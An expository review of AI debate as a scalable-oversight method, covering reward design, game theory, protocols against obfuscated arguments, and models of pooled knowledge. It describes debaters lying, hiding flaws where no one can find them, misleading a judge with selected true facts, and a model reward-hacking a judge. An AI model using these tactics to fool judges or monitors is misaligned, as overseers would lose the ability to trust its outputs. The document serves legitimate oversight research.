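# Adversarial incentives in AI debate: why rewarding the winner can fail to produce the best joint output

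## How AI debate works and what its debaters are rewarded for

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work a person, or a weaker model, cannot check alone. Two AI models argue before a judge, the judge decides which has the better case, and the winner earns the larger reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Debate is meant to address a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning: the model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. A program can score arithmetic, but nobody has a program that scores research reports, so a person has to understand the report first. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how far a person can help. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise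 success at others they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. On the hardest tasks, a person may be unable to tell good work from bad even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could arise inside an AI company when an agent works for twelve hours in a sealed datacentre, does one to two weeks' worth of human research, and sends back something like a scientific paper.

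One inexpensive way to score a model's answers is to use another model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge reads each answer and its score becomes the training reward. The judge makes mistakes, and training favours whatever it mistakenly scores highly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a good example. Through the day a boss drops nine letters, in order, onto a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The model reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain, put letter 9 on top, and answered 2⁷ = 128, insisting at length that its logic was sound. The judge followed the steps and agreed. But letter 9 may already be finished, or may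 arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9 instead of one, and the total is 704. A second model with an incentive to look for the error might have pointed it out.

### One debate, from question to reward

In the original design, two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters pick one line of disagreement and follow it until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never reads a full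 list of the merits of either place.

Kenton and colleagues use a simpler form, in which Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob, the critic, only criticises her solution. In one debate, Alice had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. She reduced the task to finding the smallest value of a quantity E for which a certain cubic equation has three positive roots, and chose the value at which the cubic's derivative first has a real root. Bob replied that the cubic has only one real root at that value, so no three positive numbers produce it. The judge correctly ruled against Alice. A longer version of the protocol gives Alice a rebuttal before the verdict.

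The judge in these experiments is a model, and the experimenters sample its decision eight times to set the rewards. Alice's reward r is the share of votes for her, and Bob receives 1 − r. If Alice gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The reward is constant-sum because, apart from penalties for overlong or badly formatted text, the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses. Subtracting one half from each reward would make the total zero, as in the zero-sum game of the 2018 proposal, without changing what either debater should do.

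To train on these numbers, Kenton and colleagues stop a debate at a randomly chosen turn, have the model write several versions of that turn, and continue the debate from each version to a verdict. Suppose Bob writes two critiques of the same solution. After the first, the judge casts six votes for Alice, and Bob earns 0.25. After the second, Alice gets two votes and Bob earns 0.75. The update makes critiques like the second more probable. The same network also plays Alice, so other examples in the same batch push it towards solutions that hold up under such critiques. Training in the debate runs doesn't use the correct answer to the problem; the experimenters held back the answer key to measure the effects of training.

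### Winning, a correct verdict and the best output

The reward r therefore measures votes, and a debater wins by getting them. The judge's verdict is correct if it matches the facts, and the best output is the best answer that the debaters' combined knowledge allows. An overseer wants both a correct verdict and the best output, and rewards winning in the hope that this will produce them.

A debate can produce a winner, and even a correct verdict, without producing the best joint answer. The judge who accepted 128 letter orders rewarded a wrong answer. In the debate over the cubic, the better argument won and the verdict was right, but nobody found the minimum. Experimenters who care about the difference between winning and a correct verdict measure the two separately. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses each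 model's win rate against other versions of itself to indicate how well it learned its training objective. It uses how often the judge picked the right answer to indicate whether that objective was useful.

The gap between a correct verdict and the best output is widest when each debater has private knowledge, meaning relevant facts that the other lacks. Suppose a patient with an infection already takes a blood thinner. Debater A has seen the kidney tests and knows that the patient clears drugs slowly, so a normal dose of either available antibiotic would build up in the blood. Debater B knows that antibiotic X interacts dangerously with the blood thinner and that antibiotic Y does not. Working alone, A recommends X at a reduced dose and B recommends Y at the normal dose. The best plan is Y at a reduced dose, and finding it requires both facts.

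When the two debate, each has a true and damaging objection to the other's plan. If the interaction could kill the patient and the overdose would do less harm, the judge should prefer B's plan. If the judge does, B wins and the verdict on the two plans is correct, but the patient still gets the wrong dose.

Under the original rules, A would be conceding if it heard about the interaction and then proposed Y at a reduced dose. Irving and colleagues consider a debater who answers the case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, and hold that this debater should lose because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They grant that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but defend it because they care about the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. That defence seems fair when the debaters are copies of one model with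 the same information, but it is much less convincing for A and B, since neither could have opened with the best plan. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, treats this situation abstractly and calls the knowledge compositional.

Competition brings out both facts in the example, because A has to mention the kidneys to attack B's dose and B has to mention the interaction to attack A's drug. An attentive judge could put the two together, but when the debaters receive r and 1 − r, neither is rewarded for doing so.

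### The game theory needed later

Whether debaters will combine what they know depends on what each gains by it, given what the other does. In game theory, a payoff is what a player receives at the end of the game; in debate, it is the reward. For example, two debaters, A and B, might each choose between a brief and a long speech before a judge who favors longer speeches, a bias that Kenton and colleagues observed in practice. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

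| | B speaks briefly | B speaks at length |
|---|---|---|
| **A speaks briefly** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| **A speaks at length** | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest reward against a given choice by the other player. If B is brief, A's best response is to go long (0.75 rather than 0.5), and if B goes long, it is still to go long (0.5 rather than 0.25). Going long is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both go long. Each gets the same reward as if both had been brief, but the judge has more to read.

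A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both debaters giving long speeches is one example. An equilibrium can also exist without dominant strategies, and it can be a poor result for everyone in it. Suppose two co-writers earn 2 each if both use tables, 1 each if both use prose, and nothing if they differ. Each does best by matching the other, so neither has a dominant strategy. "Both tables" and "both prose" are both equilibria, although both writers would prefer the first.

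When players move in turn, some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose Ann can either stop, which gives each player 1 point, or pass the move to Ben, who can give each player 2 points or 0. If Ben plans to choose 0, Ann's best response is to stop, and the plan doesn't lower Ben's score because he never has to act on it. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though Ben would choose 2 if Ann passed. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules it out by requiring every move to be the mover's best choice from that point on. We can find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, which starts from the last move. Ben would choose 2, so Ann passes.

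Reasoning backwards does not always lead to a good outcome. In a three-day example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the first player quits on day one and the payoffs are 1 and 0, although both players would do better with either possible day-three outcome, (3, 3) or (2, 5). The first player quits because the second would end the game on day two and has no way to promise otherwise.

Language models learn to debate through rewards rather than by working through game trees, so the equilibrium is a prediction about where training will settle. Buhl and colleagues expect training to approach it because good play earns reward, but they note that a model may never try certain winning moves, in which case training cannot reinforce them. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of settling by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After roughly 40% of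 training, neither side was clearly still improving, and the researchers saw no cycling between strategies.

The debaters' rewards, r and 1 − r, sum to 1 whether the patient's treatment plan is excellent or terrible, so a better plan doesn't increase their total reward. Young's model of debate therefore starts with a payoff that both debaters get from the quality of the joint output, and adds a competitive bonus for playing to win.

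### Debate as advice, debate as training, and the alternatives with no opponent

People use the word "debate" for two different things. In the first, the debate informs a judge who has to make a decision. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, showed them a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The experiment didn't train any model, so the debate could change only the judge's opinion.

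In the second job, the verdict is a training reward, and its effect on the model matters more than who reads it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post about the DeepMind experiments that when the trained model is in use, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest. In their view, Bob may even lie in training, provided that Alice's first answers come out correct and aligned. Someone relying on a debate for advice could hardly accept such lies. If the debaters discussing the treatment plan reached the right drug and dose in a third turn, the system would discard that turn, and the debate could help only by improving future opening answers.

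The judge's errors also matter differently in the two jobs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that a judge who approves a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right one only withholds a reward. They also distinguish judged debate from methods, also often called debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade.

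To measure what the opponent contributes, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert adviser argues for one answer and has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. The judge questions the adviser, who defends the wrong answer half the time. That even split is harsh on consultancy, since a real model may be right far more often. Elasky and colleagues therefore prefer open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer it produced itself.

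A judge who hears only one consultant also tends to agree with it. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time before they retrained it as a judge to correct this tendency. They also introduced a tougher comparison for debate, called double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both cases side by side. Any remaining advantage of debate must come from the debaters' replies to each other. In their reading-comprehension experiments, double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single consultant, which suggests that much of debate's benefit there came from letting the judge hear a second side.

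The reward can turn a debate into something close to double consultancy, even when the debaters can read each other's arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an abandoned design in which two models each proposed a solution and the judge scored each solution on its own quality, so the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other. In the patient example, this design would produce two separately argued plans, X at a reduced dose and Y at the normal dose. The judge would have to notice that the reasons for each plan show what to correct in the other.

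## Why debaters are rewarded for winning

The case for rewarding debaters for winning depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training on wins will push both debaters towards the truth. They present the claim as empirical, and it may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

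### How a lie narrows to one checkable step

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes in a long range. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many fall in each half of the range. She correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, which commits her to 11 between 51 and 100, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that one too. Her figures must add up, so her count for one of the two halves is always too high. After six splits she is left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 times 13.

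A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty splits, and the judge would still only have to add, subtract and check one number. Alice does best by giving the true count at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this for idealised debaters with unlimited computing power. If the judge is an efficient program and the number of turns grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question, optimal play can give the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one model's answer and supporting evidence can handle problems in NP, which is believed to be a smaller class.

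They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit. The test also favored honesty because neither debater could lie about a pixel.

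### Nobody has to defend the wrong answer

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, in which case they compete over who supports it better. A constant-sum reward therefore doesn't require either debater to argue for something false. Experimenters often assign one side to lie to test whether honesty wins. Irving and colleagues see letting debaters choose their answers as a safety advantage, because training then contains no player whose job is to fool the judge. They would also have the judge punish a misleading statement once the other debater exposes it, even if that leaves the original question unanswered.

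Competition can improve answers as well as catch lies. In the vacation example, suppose the judge can reliably tell which of two destinations is better. If Alice opens with a mediocre one, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice is safe only if she opens with the best one. Here the reward for winning produces the best output, provided one debater can find it alone.

The constant sum matters because it leaves the debaters nothing to gain jointly by keeping quiet about each other's mistakes.

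### The economic case for advocates

Economists have a different argument for competition, which concerns effort rather than lying. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might hire people to argue for opposite causes instead of one neutral investigator. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker can move in direction A, move in direction B, or keep the status quo. Evidence for only one direction justifies moving that way, while evidence for both or neither justifies keeping the status quo. Nobody can verify how hard an investigator searched or write the evidence into a contract, so pay can depend only on the decision.

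Suppose that a search on either side finds evidence half the time, and that a lone investigator gets a bonus whenever the decision departs from the status quo. An investigator who searches only one side gets the bonus half the time. Searching both sides takes more effort but doesn't improve those odds, because findings on opposite sides cancel out and the chance of finding evidence for exactly one side is still half. A bigger bonus for one side only makes it more attractive to search that side alone, and a bonus for keeping the status quo rewards the investigator for not searching at all.

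Suppose each side instead has its own advocate, who collects a bonus only if the decision favors that side. If B's advocate searches, A's advocate wins a quarter of the time by searching and never by sitting idle, so any bonus worth more than four times the cost of a search is enough to make both search. More generally, if a search succeeds with probability x, an advocate's search raises the chance of a bonus by x(1 − x), which is always more than the x(1 − 2x) a lone investigator gains from a second search.

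This applies fairly directly to debate. A model rewarded when the judge approves of its answer has little reason to use computation to look for flaws in it, while a critic rewarded for exposing flaws has a reason to look. Beniers and colleagues add a complication that favours rewarding each debater by its share of the judge's votes. Once A's advocate has found evidence, B's advocate can only restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless restoring it is rewarded. Vote sharing does reward it, since a debater who moves the judge from two votes in eight to four raises its reward from 0.25 to 0.5.

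The analogy to debate is weaker in two other places. The advocates in this model can't forge or conceal evidence, whereas debaters can do both. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi study opposed parties who choose what to disclose to a court, and find that cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes the court's decisions worse. The advocates' pay also isn't constant-sum, because neither gets a bonus when the status quo stands. The model supports giving agents opposed causes, and rewarding them with r and 1 − r is only one way to do that.

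It also matters who combines the evidence. In the economic model, the decision maker combines it and can choose the status quo, which is the right choice when both searches succeed. The judge of the two treatment plans has no such option because both plans are flawed.

### When true statements mislead the judge

Debate can also go wrong when neither side says anything false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a long list of features, all of which the debaters can see. Each debater gives a numerical answer to a question, and then they take turns revealing features, up to N each. They reveal only true values, on the assumption that the judge could check a disputed one and punish a lie. The judge updates correctly on what they reveal and estimates the answer. Each debater's reward is the distance from that estimate to its opponent's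 answer, minus the distance from the estimate to its own.

Suppose each debater can reveal at most N features. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate finds the truth whenever the answer depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant without help. For example, let N = 3, and let the question be whether every valve in a plant works, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Before the debate, the judge gives each valve an even chance of working, independently of the others. If the plant has three working valves and no others, a debater who answers 1 can reveal all three, and the opponent has no way to counter this.

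When all six valves work, the debater that answers 1 can reveal only three of them. The opponent spends its turns on true but irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the walls. Three valves remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that all six work at 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. A debater that foresees this does best to answer 1/8 from the start, even though it can see that the right answer is 1. Together the debaters have six turns, exactly enough to reveal every valve, but the reward gives the opponent no reason to reveal any.

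Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate may have failed if a debater's reward changes a lot when the speaking order is reversed. That test would miss this failure, because the judge ends at 1/8 whoever speaks first.

### When nobody can find the false step

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half contained the lie. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where, a difficulty now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Lying is easier than refuting the lie here, because to show which statement is false, Bob would have to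 factor the number, and no published method does that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, get around this by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this at each level down until human judgment settles the last subclaim. At each level, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

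Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point.

Bob could now defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it, so the protocol lets an honest prover win only with a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a small chance p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρp chance of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of published studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4, because reversing the majority would mean overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter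 of the supporting ones. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to defeat the proof.

Alice is guaranteed to answer nearly all questions correctly if the prover can supply stable arguments and knows the answer to every subclaim in them. This guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob chooses a best response to it. Bob's winning strategy may therefore depend on exactly how Alice cheats. It also takes more computation than Alice's, and the extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small.

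Stability protects only the honest prover. If an argument is unstable, Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average, but an honest Alice may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Their July 2026 revision corrects the original definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Alice now states which of her subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that one.

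Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the claim. Bob can find one of these about a quarter of the time by picking at random, without knowing which they are. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error would reverse the result, so Bob would object and she would lose.

The chance of catching a lie falls with every level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a wrong answer, so about 190 runs are enough to be 95% sure of catching it. That is far fewer than the 970,299 subclaims at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 branches at each step. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human judge questions and read the answers.

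With enough repetition, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect training to reach this kind of equilibrium more easily than a Stackelberg equilibrium. However, both protocols have the same stability requirement, and an overseer can't learn from either proof how many real research reports or medical recommendations rest on stable arguments.

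### What a correct verdict leaves open

The theorems for all three protocols cover only whether the debate reaches the correct answer. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward "the most useful true thing", but their theorem doesn't cover usefulness. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

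The guarantees also don't give debaters a reason to combine what they know. Both protocols guarantee a win for an honest prover only if that prover can answer every subclaim in the argument. In the patient example, debater A doesn't know about the drug interaction and debater B doesn't know about the kidneys, so neither meets this condition, although together they know everything the argument requires. Even if someone else proposed antibiotic Y at a reduced dose, the debaters might be unable to defend it.

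## When two debaters could do better together than either alone

In the patient example, the best plan needed facts from both debaters. Young uses geometry to measure how much two such debaters could gain by combining what they know. The gain is the difference between the best output they could produce together and the best either could produce alone.

### Knowledge as a subspace, quality as a direction

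We can represent each possible output as an arrow of length 1 from a common starting point, with axes that stand for features of the output. For a treatment plan, one axis could measure how well the dose suits the patient's kidneys, and another could measure how well the drug suits the patient's other medicines. A debater can produce only arrows built from the features it knows. These arrows lie in a subspace, which is a line if the debater knows one feature, a plane if it knows two, and so on.

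Quality is another arrow of length 1, called w, which points towards the ideal output. An output's score is how far it reaches in w's direction, which is 1 if it points the same way as w and 0 if it is at right angles to w. A debater whose subspace doesn't contain w does best by pointing along w's projection onto the subspace (the shadow w casts on it), and its score is the length of that projection.

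Suppose the dose and the choice of drug matter equally. Then w lies at 45 degrees to both axes, and its projection onto each has length 1/√2, or about 0.71. Debater A can score 0.71 by getting the dose right, and debater B can score the same by getting the drug right. A plan that gets both right points along w and scores 1.

In symbols, let V_A and V_B be the two subspaces, and let Π_V w be the projection of w onto a subspace V. The best scores are then:

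- for A alone, K_A = ‖Π_{V_A} w‖
- for B alone, K_B = ‖Π_{V_B} w‖
- for both together, R = ‖Π_{V_A+V_B} w‖

The sum V_A + V_B contains every arrow made by adding an arrow in V_A to an arrow in V_B. R is the cooperative optimum, the quality of the joint output when both debaters contribute their best knowledge.

### How much pooling adds

Let A be the better debater and write K for its score. The part of w that the two debaters can reach together splits into two pieces at right angles. One lies in A's subspace and has length K. The other lies outside A's subspace, and the debaters can reach it only with B's help. Young calls its length η (eta) the private information value. By Pythagoras' theorem, R² = K² + η², so the gain from pooling is

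Δ = R − K = √(K² + η²) − K.

B can know a lot and still have a small η, because η excludes anything that A already knows or that doesn't affect quality.

Suppose K = 0.7. If η = 0.1, then R = √0.50 ≈ 0.707, and the gain is about 0.007. If η = 0.7, then R = √0.98 ≈ 0.99, and the gain is about 0.29. The gain grows about fortyfold when η grows sevenfold because the gain Δ equals η²/(R + K). This is close to η²/(2K) when η is small, so doubling a small η roughly quadruples the gain. Young concludes that a debate is unlikely to be worthwhile when the second debater adds little.

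### Shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge

Young distinguishes three cases. When knowledge is shared, B adds nothing relevant, so η and Δ are both zero. The simplest example is two copies of one model. Their subspaces are identical, and adding a subspace to itself leaves it unchanged, so R = K. Young extends this to models trained on the same data and concludes that debate between them can do no better than RLAIF with a single model.

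One-sided knowledge means that one debater knows the better output and the other doesn't. If that debater knows the best output, Δ is zero, because Δ measures the gain over the better debater, who already scores R alone. Young's claim that Δ is positive under one-sided knowledge can't be right in that case. Debate could still be useful to an overseer who doesn't know which debater to trust, but Δ doesn't measure this benefit. If A's answer scores 0.9 and B's scores 0.5, picking one at random gives 0.7 on average, while a debate that reliably exposes the worse answer gives 0.9.

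Young's example of one-sided knowledge has the same geometry as the treatment plan, plus one feature that both debaters know and that doesn't affect quality. Each debater knows one feature that the other lacks, and w lies halfway between those two features. Young states that in equilibrium A reveals the best output, but that output is in neither debater's subspace, so A can reveal only its own half. In the proof, the judge scores the combination of the two halves, so somebody has to combine them first.

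That makes the example compositional, since the best output needs private knowledge from both debaters. Whenever Δ is positive under this scoring rule, the best output lies outside both subspaces.

For the compositional case, Young switches to a rule that scores an output by the smaller of its values on two features. A knows only one feature and B knows only the other, so each scores zero alone. This rule fits medicine better than the original, which gives 0.71 to the right drug at a dangerous dose. The formula for Δ depends on the original rule, so it doesn't apply here. In Young's example, A proposes its half of the answer and B adds the missing half. Young assumes B's move instead of deriving it from B's reward, then shows that a large enough bonus for winning can stop debaters from cooperating this way.

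### R is a ceiling

The formula for R also assumes cooperation. Young justifies it by saying that debate at equilibrium can reach "any output representable in either model's subspace". But the best output in either subspace scores only K, which would make the gain zero. To reach R, the debaters need the sum of the subspaces, which also contains outputs that neither could produce alone. The whole gain therefore depends on somebody combining the two contributions, which Young assumes will happen. The paper's limitations section does describe Δ as a ceiling on debate's value.

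Language models can fall far short of such a ceiling even when they have no reason to compete. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents decisions that required facts from several members. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts favour North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway.

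Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The experimenters hadn't told the agents that the others might know different things, and the groups often agreed on an answer before the important facts came out. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion. When the experimenters put everything each agent knew into its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so the groups failed mainly because those facts didn't come out in discussion.

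Groups also lose good answers that one member already has. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss benchmark questions and then vote. On the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at least one member had the right answer on 47.5% of questions, but the team chose it on only 28%. Some of the members' right answers may have been lucky guesses. When the experimenters told the team which member had the most expertise on each question, accuracy rose only to 36%. In separate tasks where teams ranked survival equipment, members often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and everyone else's, and teams that compromised more tended to do worse.

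These agents were cooperating, so if a debate falls short of R, competition isn't necessarily the cause. An experiment on competition needs to compare the debaters with a cooperative group as well as with the ceiling.

### Do similar models gain less?

Young describes how different two debaters are by the angles between their subspaces, starting with the closest pair of directions. In a special case where all these angles equal θ and w is equally close to both debaters' directions, η = K tan(θ/2). As θ approaches 90 degrees, tan(θ/2) rises only to 1, so η never exceeds K, and Young is wrong that the gain "grows without bound". Because no score can exceed 1 either, the gain in this special case is at most 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. In general, the gain can't exceed 1 − K, even with more debaters.

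A more serious problem arises when θ is small. Suppose each debater knows a single direction, and the two directions are ten degrees apart. If w points midway between them, each debater scores about 0.996 alone and the gain is only 0.004. If w instead lies in the same plane but at right angles to the midway line, each debater scores only 0.09 alone. R is still 1, because any two different lines span a plane however close together they are, so the gain is 0.91. But to reach w, the debaters would have to subtract one output from the other and magnify the difference almost sixfold, and it is hard to see what in a debate would correspond to that.

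Young's result that identical models gain nothing therefore doesn't imply that similar models gain little without a further assumption about where w lies. This matters because Young offers the geometry as an explanation for the findings in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance. They also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and found across 12 pairs that the stronger model gained more when the two were less alike. These results are good evidence that differences between models can be useful, but they don't test Young's formula, because the study measured overlap in answers rather than angles between subspaces and included no debates.

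### What copies of one model can still add

Irving and colleagues recommended using the same weights for both debaters because debate works best when they are equally strong. Young objects that this removes debate's advantage, since neither copy can learn anything from the other.

But a copy can still help the judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do. A novice can't tell whether a move it recommends is good. A second copy can answer with a countermove, and the two can play on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. This gives the novice evidence about the move, even though the second copy has no knowledge that the first lacks.

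Young's model leaves this out because it assumes a judge who scores every output perfectly, unlike the judge in the secretary puzzle. With a perfect judge, RLAIF would already lead a single model to its best output, and debate would have no errors to correct.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge when the same model plays both proposer and critic. They tried five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, adding the critic made the judge more accurate, and the judge approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only the proposer. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate made no difference. Five pairings are too few to tell whether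 the critic's advantage at this task or a difference in general ability explains the results, but the three successes show that copies of a model can help a judge without being trained differently from each other. Kenton and colleagues found that training copies against each other can also outperform RLAIF with the same weak judge.

Two copies can also have different knowledge. Young traces differences in knowledge to training, but the GPT-4.1 agents in the evacuation task had the same training and were given different facts in their instructions. A company could do the same by giving one copy a patient's kidney tests and another the list of current medicines. η would not be zero despite their shared weights, because neither copy could work out the other's documents from its training.

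Even copies with identical information can gain from cooperating if they don't yet know what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who know only a set of rules that the judge might be using. After each debate they learn the verdict, but never the correct answer. Cooperating debaters can plan both sides of the argument so that the verdict tells them as much as possible about the judge's rule. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some problems, cooperating debaters can learn to give the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, while opposed debaters cannot learn to give them at all.

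That result assumes that the judge always applies its rule correctly. For any fixed number d greater than 1, cooperating debaters can learn some problems with at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts on those problems can force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

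## How a bonus for winning can block the best joint output

Debaters with different knowledge reach the cooperative optimum only if someone combines what they know, and a reward for winning can remove the incentive to do so. Young analyzes a small game with two debaters and two possible moves, and derives an exact limit on how large the reward for winning can be before cooperation stops. The limit depends a good deal on how the overseer gives the reward, the order in which the debaters move, and what the judge counts as winning.

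### Two debaters with two choices each

Each debater can either offer its best private knowledge towards a joint answer or argue for its own answer. Young labels the first move g, for "generous", and the second s, for "strategic".

The quality of the result depends on both choices. If both contribute openly, it is R, the cooperative optimum. If both play for position, it is P, the uncoordinated score. If only one contributes openly, it is S, the mismatch score. Young assumes that R > P > S, so a mismatch is the worst outcome.

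In the patient example, two debaters that are open with each other find the best plan. If both try to win instead, the judge has to choose between two flawed plans. Now suppose only A cooperates. It drops its own plan and fills in only the dosing half of a joint one, while B writes a complete plan with the normal dose. The chart then lists two different doses, which could be worse than either plan alone.

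We can set R = 1, P = 0.7 and S = 0.2. The 0.7 is roughly what either plan scored when the drug and the dose mattered equally, and the 0.2 is simply a low number.

Both debaters receive the quality score, and a debater that plays for position also receives the competitive bonus λ. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B contributes openly | B plays for position |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes openly** | R, R | S, S + λ |
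| **A plays for position** | S + λ, S | P + λ, P + λ |

### Working backwards from B's move

A moves first, and B sees A's move before choosing. To find the subgame-perfect equilibrium, we start with B.

If A has played for position, B gets S for contributing openly and P + λ for playing for position. Since P is greater than S, B plays for position even if the bonus λ is zero.

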